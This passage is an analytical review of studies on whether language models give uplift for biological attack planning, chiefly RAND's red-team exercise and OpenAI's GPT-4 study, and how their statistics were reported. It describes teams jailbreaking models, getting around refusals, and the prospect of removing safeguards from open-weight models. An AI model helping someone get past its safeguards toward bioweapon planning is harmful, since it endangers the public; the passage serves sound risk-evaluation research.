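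The largest difference in the models' favour was in operational planning, where Model A teams scored 0.88 points higher than internet-only teams (p = 0.14), and each scored at least as high as the internet-only team in the same scenario. On biology, Model A teams scored 0.50 points lower (p = 0.68). One Model A team got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, the lowest biology score in the study. The operational result is one of four such comparisons and is not significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons, which limits its value as a warning sign.

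The chat logs and interviews help explain the scores. Model A refused many detailed questions, and one team gave up on it and "defaulted to using Google instead". Model B answered more readily, but its answers were piecemeal and needed checking. (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models also often gave wrong advice in a later laboratory trial.) The Model B team in the first scenario said it was getting the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 regular teams. This is a reason to be cautious about the hackathon participants' praise for the uncensored model.

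### What the extra teams suggest about skill

The two inexperienced teams scored 2.12 with Model A and 1.25 with Model B, while the regular teams in the same scenario scored between 2.37 and 3.57. So access to a model did not bring these novices up to the level of people with relevant experience. RAND could not tell whether it helped them at all, because the study had no equally inexperienced team working with the internet alone. This is a serious gap for the open-weights debate, which is largely about what models do for people without expertise.

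The black cell scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 cells. Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs, talked to the team, and concluded that its jailbreaking skills had made no difference, although the score might suggest that people who know how to handle a model can get much more out of it. The team drew the biological part of its plan mainly from careful reading of published papers and did not rely on the model for its central tactics.

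The black cell's score is also less impressive than it looks. The team started and finished late, so only four experts marked its plan, without the two-day meeting in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off the black cell's score leaves about 4.7, below the 5.11 that one regular Model A team achieved.

Jeff Kaufman, commenting on a forum post about the study, suggested that people who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or that the result was due to chance in who ended up on which team. A result from one team isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Mouton and colleagues concluded more generally that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

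### What four teams against four could detect

How large an effect RAND could detect depended on how much the teams varied for other reasons. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.58 points for the internet-only teams, 1.25 for Model A and 0.65 for Model B. Standard t-tests on the team scores give the following figures:

| Comparison with the four internet-only teams | Observed difference | Smallest difference that would be significant | True difference needed for 80% power | 95% confidence interval |
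|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (4 teams) | +0.12 | 1.7 | 2.3 | −1.6 to +1.8 |
| Model B (4 teams) | −0.56 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Both models (8 teams) | −0.22 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

Comparing teams only within the same scenario gives nearly the same thresholds.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which matches the smallest difference that would be statistically significant with both models combined. But if the true effect were exactly 1.0 point, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. Mouton and colleagues also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. With a two-sided test, the sample would need to be closer to 16 times larger, or nearly 200 teams.

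The study does not rule out that Model A substantially improves attack plans. At the upper end of the interval for Model A, an average plan's score would rise from 3.5 to 5.3. On RAND's scale, a 3 has "significant flaws" and a 5 has "several modest flaws". The results are evidence against Model A making the average plan satisfactory, since 5.3 is still well short of the 7 that would require.

The combined comparison looks more reassuring because it is consistent with an average improvement of at most 0.8 points, but it treats the two models as interchangeable. Mouton and colleagues thought the models differed, and a real attacker could choose the more useful one.

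The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. The study had so few teams that excluding this scenario turns Model A's average advantage of 0.12 points into a disadvantage of 0.25 points.

The researchers also read all the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams with models a meaningful benefit over the others. This evidence doesn't depend on the number of teams, and it supports their conclusion better than the scores do. But it rests on the researchers' own judgement, and outsiders can't check it because RAND published only short excerpts of the logs.

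### Three versions of the finding

RAND described the study publicly at least three times, and each description supports a different reading.

RAND published a preliminary report on 16 October 2023, before it had compared the two groups. The next day, its newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) stated that models can produce outputs that "could assist in planning a biological attack". The following sentence cautioned that it "remains to be seen" whether these outputs go beyond what is already online. Quoting only the first sentence makes an open question look like evidence that chatbots help terrorists. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, a summary of the preliminary report, describes the models' advice as "actionable planning guidance", though it also lists the real-world effect as an open question.

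The final report has three key findings that bear on the debate, and they are in some tension. Mouton and colleagues reported no significant difference and concluded that attack planning "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier". They also wrote that they had not measured how far beyond it lies. Finally, they wrote that troubling outputs mostly mirrored what is already online, "suggesting that LLMs do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning.

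The first two findings, that the task is out of the models' reach and that the size of the gap is unknown, do not strictly contradict each other. But a null result from 12 teams cannot show that the task is out of reach at all, because the scores in RAND's study are compatible with a model that hinders planning and with one that helps it considerably. Mouton and colleagues took the idea of a frontier from research on consultants, who did much better work with a model on some tasks but were 19% less likely to find the correct answer on a task beyond the model's abilities. They were more careful near the end, where they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In the abstract, they wrote that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk", where "measurably" is accurate but easy to lose in a summary.

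Two of the conversations that RAND presented as concerning in October reappear in its final report in January as examples of "unfortunate" outputs, meaning problematic ones that do not add substantially to the danger. RAND's assessment changed because of the comparison with information on the internet, which is a good reason to revise it. Anyone who still cites the October excerpts as a warning should also mention the same researchers' later assessment.

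RAND was blunter in its press release, headlined *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. In *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter that accompanied the final report, RAND wrote that existing models are "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and "do not increase the operational risk". This wording omitted both the qualifier "substantially" and the statistics. Both texts also made claims about the risk of an attack, although the study had scored only the quality of written plans. RAND did add that models might become more useful, so even this version was not a judgment about later models.

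The news site DailyAI (2024) used the press release's headline as the title of the report and summarized the result as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google". RAND had not said whether ChatGPT was one of the models. DailyAI also thought the study had confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a model might save an attacker some searching but would not do the hard laboratory work. The study could not confirm this because it involved no laboratory work.

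A LessWrong post about the report was first titled "RAND doesn't believe current LLMs are helpful for bioweapons development". The replacement title avoided attributing such a specific belief to a large organisation, but it said that RAND "finds no effect", which presents a null result as evidence of absence. Lizka (2024) reused that title on the Effective Altruism Forum for *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. Lizka had previously shared claims that models might help attackers and wanted to give the negative result equal attention, which is the opposite of selective citation.

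Both posts also repeated an arithmetic error by Mouton and colleagues. To show how rare biological terrorism is, they counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years and gave the share as 0.0001%. The correct share is about 0.017%, which is still very low but more than 100 times the figure in the posts.

### Walsh's criticisms

In March, Matthew Walsh (2024) reviewed the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, together with an OpenAI study published days after it. His main complaint was overstatement. He quoted RAND as concluding that models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and objected that the researchers had tested only whether models help people write plans. He attributed the quotation to the report and press release together. It is not in the report, so his criticism applies mainly to how RAND publicised the study.

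Walsh correctly noted that the same difference in scores could have been significant with more participants, but this does not favour either side. RAND's combined difference was negative, so a large enough study with the same averages would have found that models made the plans worse. For Model A's advantage of 0.12 points to become significant, with the same spread of scores, RAND would have needed about 500 teams in each group. Critics can fairly say that the study might have missed a real benefit, but not that it found one and had too few teams to confirm it.

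Walsh also argued that reducing plans to numbers makes it harder to see why they failed. Two plans can both score 3 for different reasons, and a government trying to prevent attacks would want to know which steps the planners failed at and whether a model helped with any of them. Mouton and colleagues agreed that plans with the same score could have different problems, and proposed splitting the criteria more finely in future. Finer criteria would have made this study more informative even with 12 teams.

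He also objected that nobody could compare the result with those for other models, because RAND had not named the models it used. But he credited RAND with using four open-ended scenarios, which he thought made its results easier to generalise than those from a single fixed task.

### Safeguards, and what the study can say about open weights

The most important objection for the open-weights debate came from Chris Leong, who commented on Lizka's post that the models had their safeguards in place. A team with an open-weight model could have removed them or trained the model further to make it better at the task. A commenter on LessWrong made the same point and thought the results were better evidence about releasing a model through a company's servers than about publishing its weights. Mouton and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards,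 which they thought might be less capable for the time being.

A forum user called aogara agreed that RAND should have included unfiltered models but doubted that leaving them out had changed the results much. aogara cited the black cell, whose members knew how to get past the model's refusals and still found published papers more useful.

This reply is reasonable, but it rests on thin evidence from one team. That team used Model B, which had also answered the regular teams fairly freely. Most of the refusals came from Model A, and RAND never gave Model A to a team of skilled jailbreakers. The regular Model B teams' results give aogara some further support, since one team found the safeguards easy to get around and none scored above 3.4. Access to a model that answered freely was clearly not enough to produce a good plan. It is unknown whether Model A would have helped more if it had answered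 everything. Another commenter proposed the obvious test of repeating the exercise with a version of Llama 2 whose safeguards had been removed.

The study can therefore support a limited claim about open weights. In the summer of 2023, two models with imperfect safeguards did not detectably improve attack plans written by people who mostly had relevant research experience. If the open-weight models of the time were weaker than these two, they probably would not have made a dramatic difference to such people either. But that inference depends on how the unnamed models compared with the open-weight ones and on how much refusals held the teams back, and it does not cover novices.

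The study cannot show whether publishing weights adds to the risk from closed models, because it did not compare an open-weight model with a closed one. Policy documents soon quoted the result in that argument anyway. The findings apply to the models of summer 2023. One LessWrong commenter expected that they might change "possibly dramatically" with the next generation, and wanted developers to have RAND repeat the study before releasing new models. RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion about newer models, including an open-weight one.

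## January 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 study and the dispute over its statistics

Days after RAND's final report, OpenAI published a second controlled study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 100 people working alone, whereas RAND had compared 12 teams. People with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on average than people with only the internet. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant, but added in a footnote that one of them would have been if it had run only that test. Writers soon cited these results both to reassure readers and to alarm them.

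### A hundred people and five tasks

Half of the participants had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other half were students in a loose sense, required to have taken at least one university course in biology. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each half to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

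Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had also worked on RAND's study, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants did the tasks in random order during a supervised session of up to five hours, and all but two finished.

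Graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored each written answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Walsh pointed out that on the accuracy scale, someone who missed an early step but got everything after it right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. If GPT-4 helped such a person with the later steps, the scores would not show it.

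Experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Students had the public version, without browsing or other tools, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, which OpenAI let them use only at a monitored site with their phones confiscated. The expert comparison was therefore the closest anyone had come to a controlled test of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the study did not test what such a model would do for novices. (A follow-up in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared the internet, a newer model and a research-only version of that model, with both experts and novices.)

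### The gains

| Participants | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version, which did not refuse | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | Public version | +0.25 | +0.41 |

These gains are in points on the 10-point scale. On magnification and formulation, students with the model did as well as experts without it. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, made the tasks feel easier or led to more inventive answers.

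The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but they also had a model that didn't refuse, and the study can't separate the two explanations. By a rough automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts, though the reason it gave was that the students were unrepresentative.

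The gains in completeness are also hard to interpret. People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, and OpenAI suggested that people searching without it may not write down every relevant detail they find. The graders weren't told who had used GPT-4, but longer answers might have given them a hint.

In its summary, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". Participants did not create any biological threats, and Walsh objected that the experiment measured only access to information. OpenAI was more worried in its discussion section, writing that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It thought that its use of the research version, its larger sample, and its different tasks and scoring might explain why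 its conclusions differed from RAND's.

OpenAI also reported that dangerous material was easier to find online than it had expected, with detailed methods "just a quick internet search away". This supports the argument that models add little to what is already public. But on every task except ideation, very few participants scored 9 or 10. Although the information may well be online, most participants, including biologists with PhDs, did not put together a complete answer in the time they had.

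### How the Bonferroni correction works

A test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect, and running more tests raises the chance of getting at least one. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the Bonferroni correction, gives the example of five tests, where that chance can be as high as 25%. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five would use a 1% threshold, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or below.

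OpenAI ran a separate t-test for each combination of five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50 tests. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false positive at a significance threshold of 0.05. Correcting for this by dividing 0.05 by 50 gives a threshold of 0.001, and none of the differences was significant at that level. Correcting for only the ten accuracy tests would have given a threshold of 0.005.

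This protection reduces statistical power. If an uncorrected test with 25 people per group would detect the model's true effect 80% of the time, the same test at a threshold of 0.001 would detect it only about 24% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

In the footnote, OpenAI wrote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". Total accuracy is the sum of a person's accuracy scores on the five tasks, so comparing the groups' totals requires one test per cohort instead of five. The test is also more sensitive, because good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out.

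In the footnote, "this difference" could refer to the experts, the students or everyone together. It most likely refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, which is implausibly small on a 10-point scale.

The footnote also gives no p-value, so readers can't tell whether the result passed the 5% threshold easily or barely. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and make it easier for one to count as significant. If the experts' gain barely passed, the conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points. The data would then be compatible with no benefit, but also with a gain of nearly two points, which is hard to reconcile with "at most a mild uplift".

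A result that barely reaches statistical significance is weak evidence. By a formula Halsey gives, data with a p-value of 0.05 are at most about 2.5 times more likely if there is an effect than if there is none. At a p-value of 0.01, the maximum is about 8. The missing p-value therefore matters more than whether the result is labelled "significant".

### Was the correction appropriate?

OpenAI wrote that many statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, but that a false negative may do far more harm when testing whether a model is dangerous. It also wrote that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be enough to cause concern. Despite these doubts, it based its main conclusion on a strict statistical correction and put the uncorrected result in a footnote.

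Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the correction was a mistake, though probably an innocent one. Researchers use it to guard against trying many comparisons and reporting the one that happens to look interesting. Marcus wrote that OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He argued that this hypothesis needed only one test, which OpenAI had admitted would be significant.

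Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, list published advice ranging from abandoning such corrections to warning that the arguments against them often rest on misconceptions. They propose correcting if and only if researchers emphasise some results because their p-values are small. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported all 50 results without correction if it gave them equal emphasis, but it could not then have singled any out as significant.

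The rule supports Marcus only if total accuracy was the main test all along, rather than one chosen because it came out significant when innovation, time and difficulty showed no clear difference. OpenAI did not designate a main metric among its five, but it listed accuracy first and its headline conclusion is about accuracy, so Marcus's reading is plausible. He is right that correcting for 50 tests was a poor way to answer the study's central question. But without a plan that named the main test in advance, or even a p-value, his claim that the result "should be viewed as significant" is too confident. He also proposed a good remedy, a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no correction.

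Marcus also argued that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, so OpenAI had not shown that GPT-4 was harmless. Ordinary significance tests indeed cannot prove a null hypothesis. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, but OpenAI had no agreed threshold for how small that is.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) later tried to set a threshold for uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon. They required a gain to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and to cover at least 10% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 0.9 points, and the experts in OpenAI's study gained 0.88. The 0.02-point difference has no bearing on how dangerous GPT-4 was, so it mostly shows how arbitrary such thresholds are.

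His broadest argument was that even a tiny effect could be disastrous when the possible harm is a pandemic, since a single malicious expert might be enough. He added that we could learn nothing about GPT-5 from a reassuring result for GPT-4. Both points are reasonable, but the argument about tiny effects would apply after any study, including one that found no difference, because no experiment can rule out an effect that small. It is therefore a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, not evidence that GPT-4 helped anyone. OpenAI thought that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

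Marcus also complained that companies' white papers are not peer reviewed, and said he would have sent this one back for revision. Walsh worried about a perceived conflict of interest when AI companies fund studies of their own models, but pointed out that outside researchers can't necessarily get modified models like the one OpenAI gave its experts. Independent researchers don't have this problem with open-weight models, because they can remove the refusals themselves. In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed the uncorrected result in a footnote, which is how its critics learned about it.

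### Marcus's numbers

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it chose as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Marcus pointed to the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He wrote that one could read this as experts being four times more likely to succeed with a language model, and found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the media had noted it.

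The ratio is correct, but it is based on five people. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35, far from significant, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −6 to +31 percentage points. If one more expert in the control group had scored 8, the ratio would have been two instead of four. "Succeed" is also too strong, because OpenAI wrote that in principle only a score of 10 indicates that someone would complete the step successfully.

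Marcus chose this figure from five tasks after seeing the results, and a correction for multiple comparisons guards against that kind of selection. He had also just criticised OpenAI's threshold as arbitrary and complained that using thresholds loses information.

He made a broader argument from the fact that the experts with GPT-4 did better on average on all five tasks. The chance of five coin tosses all coming up tails, he wrote, is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so by this crude measure the result is significant. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. If chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task. If the correlation between an expert's scores on any two tasks is 0.5, a group given a useless model would still have the higher average on all five about one time in six.

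The experts' consistent lead is still some evidence that GPT-4 helped. The total-accuracy test uses that evidence properly because it counts each person once, and it supports Marcus's argument better than the fourfold ratio or the coin tosses do.

OpenAI's threshold table shows no statistically significant difference on any task, but it also shows a fourfold increase on one task, a difference of three people. Either side could therefore cite the table selectively.

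### Reassuring and alarming headlines

Bloomberg, Quartz and the newsletter The Batch presented the study as good news, and all three reported a result about written answers as a statement about the risk of an attack. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* mentioned neither statistical significance nor the footnote, and Marcus quoted the article's opening as an example of what he was arguing against. Quartz went further, saying at the start that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, though it later quoted OpenAI's view that the model might help experts find information. The Batch titled its item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and described the additional risk as "negligible".

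Other writers were more sarcastic or suspicious. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* joked that a few percentage points hardly matter when the outcome might be the end of humanity. It also reported the experts' gain of 0.88 points as an "8.8% increase in accuracy", which is wrong because a percentage increase depends on the starting score. A rise from 4 to 4.88, for example, is a 22% increase.

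The Verge published a sceptical article, reposted by the site techyes, under the reassuring headline *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. It reported the footnote but misread the significant result as covering all participants. It also argued that GPT-4 must be more useful than the study suggested, partly because the model has full access to the internet, although OpenAI had switched browsing off for the experiment.

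DailyAI had presented RAND's study as reassuring, but its article on OpenAI's study, *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), has the most alarming headline of the group. The article nevertheless ends by saying that readers probably don't need to worry too much. At Semafor, Anders (2024) called the result "good news, sort of" in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* and presented both the suspicious and the reassuring readings.

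The students in the GPT-4 group used the public version of the model, with its refusals in place. DailyAI reported this correctly, but Bloomberg, Gizmodo and The Verge all gave the impression that everyone in the GPT-4 groups had the unrestricted version. For the open-weights debate, this was the most misleading error in the coverage, because a reader would conclude that an unrestricted model had raised students' accuracy by only 0.25 points, and therefore that removing a model's safeguards does little for people without much expertise.

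Specialists have also described the study inconsistently. Walsh wrote that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, although OpenAI had claimed this only for total accuracy. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites the study as finding "at most a mild, non-significant uplift" and leaves out the footnote. Gupta and colleagues correctly list the study in a table as a randomised trial whose result was not significant after correction, but write in their main text that OpenAI's evaluations lacked control groups and randomisation.

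## 2024: academic reviews that called the evidence insufficient

In 2024, two groups of researchers reviewed the studies behind the open-weights debate and judged the evidence insufficient. Kapoor and colleagues published their framework for assessing marginal risk on 27 February, weeks after the RAND and OpenAI studies. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues followed in December with *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which covered only biology. Neither review settles the policy question, because "insufficient evidence" can mean that governments have no grounds to restrict release or that developers have no grounds to call it safe.

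### Six steps, applied to the hackathon

Several of the framework's authors had set out its main idea before any controlled study appeared. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called marginal risk the critical question and the evidence for it "quite limited". The later framework turns that question into a procedure by adapting threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them.

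Kapoor and colleagues picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored each on six steps. For biology, they chose the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues, in which 17 people questioned two versions of Llama 2.

| Step | What an analysis should establish | Score for the hackathon paper | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear | It specifies untrained individuals trying to cause a pandemic |
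| 2. Existing risk | How large the risk is without open models | Absent | No analysis of how such a person could attempt an attack without a model |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops attackers, and how well | Partial | It mentions scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials and equipment |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Absent | No comparison with the internet, and no evidence about how well closed models' safeguards hold |
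| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could adapt to the added risk | Absent | It proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent | It does not analyse how capabilities might develop or how far the internet could help attackers |

Steps 2 and 3 come before any claim about the model because they set the baseline. If an email filter catches phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes thousands more adds less risk than the number of messages suggests.

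The score on step 4 is right. One of the hackathon paper's co-authors had already conceded the main point in November 2023. The paper's lack of a comparison with closed models matters as much as its lack of an internet-only group, because attackers can jailbreak closed models too.

The hackathon study's scores on steps 5 and 6 also look harsh. On step 5, Kapoor and colleagues gave studies of phishing and cyberattacks at least partial credit for discussing defences without showing how well they worked. They gave the hackathon study no credit, though its researchers had also proposed defences without showing that they would work. On step 6, the researchers had anticipated the objection that the information was already online and had argued that models still save people effort. They hadn't tested that argument, but they hadn't ignored the assumption. A more generous reader might have marked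 both steps as partial, which would not have changed the result on step 4.

### What Kapoor and colleagues concluded

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but that it couldn't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. They concluded that, for several kinds of misuse, the existing studies were "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models. They kept that conclusion in the version they published later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

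"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. It called the risk "considerable" for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already documented victims. It rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low at the time.

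The framework comes closest to treating missing data as reassurance in its low rating, which it gave partly because the authors knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They also argued that attackers already used automated tools and that defenders could use the same models. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, both found the flaw. They stated that the rating assumed defenders would keep their better access to such tools as models improved.

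They did no such analysis for biology. In a footnote, they cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as finding that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack. RAND scored attack plans, not access to information. Both studies were too small to rule out a substantial effect, so the footnote should have said only that the studies did not detect an increase.

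The Open Source Initiative, an advocate of openness, reported the main conclusion more carefully. Its *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, written by one of the framework's co-authors, described the evidence as insufficient to characterise the marginal risk and did not claim that open models were safe. In their 2026 paper on managing open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues still cited the framework when they wrote that it was unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed ones.

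### Objections to the framework

Some readers of an online summary took "marginal" to mean small. One objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would not call the risk low. The researchers who proposed the framework replied that "marginal" meant added risk, not low risk, and agreed that people should assess it in advance.

Another reader asked why a study showing that language models make it easier to send personalised phishing emails at scale had scored "absent" on marginal risk. The authors replied that the study had not shown that the emails got past existing filters, or that open models were riskier than closed ones. The text of a phishing email can look innocent, so the developer of a closed model may not spot the misuse either. They said it was quite possible that AI-written emails were more effective, but that they made no claim about this.

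The reader answered that a company running a closed model can compare all the queries from one account, while nobody monitors how a downloaded model is used. This is a good point, and it also applies to biology, where a would-be attacker's questions may each sound harmless but look suspicious as a series. However, nobody in the exchange had measured how much misuse such monitoring actually catches. The authors held that an unmeasured risk is unknown, which is defensible, though readers could easily mistake an empty circle in a table of scores for a zero.

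A post from the newsletter The Real AI, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects the marginal-risk standard itself. It gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that a developer should not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's, just as this laboratory could not excuse its conduct by pointing to an equally careless one. The post is aimed at companies building the most advanced models and does not mention Kapoor and colleagues. Its argument works well against using other developers' models as the baseline, but not against using the internet, because a search engine is not another developer's reckless release.

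The framework allows either baseline, along with "other relevant reference points", so two analysts could complete all six steps for the same model and reach different answers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The choice of baseline became more important as the idea of marginal risk spread. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

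### The four studies in Peppin and colleagues' table

Peppin and colleagues asked whether the published evidence justified the attention that governments and companies were giving to AI and biological risk. They looked at specialised biological design tools as well as language models. On language models, they summarised four studies in a table, which gives these details among others:

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet? | Finding, as the review lists it |
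|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise at MIT, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic's report on Claude 3, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | Minor uplift, statistical significance unclear |

In the caption, they wrote that all the studies that made the comparison "find a non-significant increase in risk due to LLMs". Their last row contradicts this, because Anthropic had reported a minor uplift without publishing enough detail for anyone to tell whether it was significant. RAND's result doesn't fit the caption either, because the teams with models scored slightly lower on average than the teams without them. OpenAI's study did find a non-significant increase after correction, but in test scores, not in risk. The table omits OpenAI's footnote about the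 uncorrected result.

In the main text, Peppin and colleagues were more careful about Claude 3, noting that Anthropic had not fully reported its methods or the statistical significance. But a page later, they wrote that the existing evidence "suggests there is not statistically significant uplift", which treats a failure to detect uplift as evidence that there is none. They then concluded that current language models do "not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. Three small or poorly documented studies can't support that conclusion, though they can support the review's weaker one that studies in this area are nascent and limited in their methods.

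Peppin and colleagues also described OpenAI's sample as more than twice the size of RAND's. That is true of the number of people, but RAND's main comparison was based on 12 team plans, so the gap in statistical information was much larger. More usefully, Peppin and colleagues noted that Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked with RAND and OpenAI, was also involved in Anthropic's test. The three controlled studies are therefore less independent than they look.

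The review leaves out the Llama 2 hackathon, which had tested an open-weight model directly. Including it would not have added a control group, but without it the table contains almost no evidence on what happens when users remove a model's safeguards.

The review's best argument, which doesn't depend on statistics, is that obtaining information is an early stage of an attack, and the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. One of their sources was US Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, whose group ran the classroom exercise and who was warning about how quickly dangerous agents could spread, so the same figure can be read as reassuring or alarming. They were right that nobody had yet studied how help with information affects the later stages, but without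 that research, the risk could be either small or large.

Peppin and colleagues revised the paper before presenting it in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The preprint had discussed OpenAI's o1, which the company said could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but rated as posing limited risk. The published version replaced this passage with one on newer systems. OpenAI had reported that its deep research system met the company's threshold for medium risk, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. Both versions conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". The newest model in the table of studies was still Claude 3, however, so the "current" models in the conclusion were more capable than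 any tested in those studies. Both versions also warn that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible", and anyone citing the review as reassurance should include that warning.

### Who wrote the reviews

Both reviews have authors with a stake in openness. The framework's 25 authors include one who worked at Meta, which publishes the Llama models, two at EleutherAI, which also releases open models, and others at Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. Of the biology review's 13 authors, three worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, both of which release open-weight models. Kapoor and Bommasani, the framework's lead authors, also co-wrote the biology review, so the second review is not independent confirmation of the first.

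The biology review also has authors from universities and from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI policy. One of them, Stephen Casper of MIT, has argued against waiting for proof of harm. Two months after the preprint appeared, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticised a different article on evidence and AI policy for undisclosed industry ties among its authors. The framework paper gives its Meta author's affiliation but lists Percy Liang only under Stanford, although he also co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models.

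These ties are a reason to check the reviews, which readers can do for themselves. The hackathon had no internet-only group, regardless of who points this out, and the caption about "non-significant" results would still be wrong if nobody at Cohere had worked on it.

### Who has to prove what

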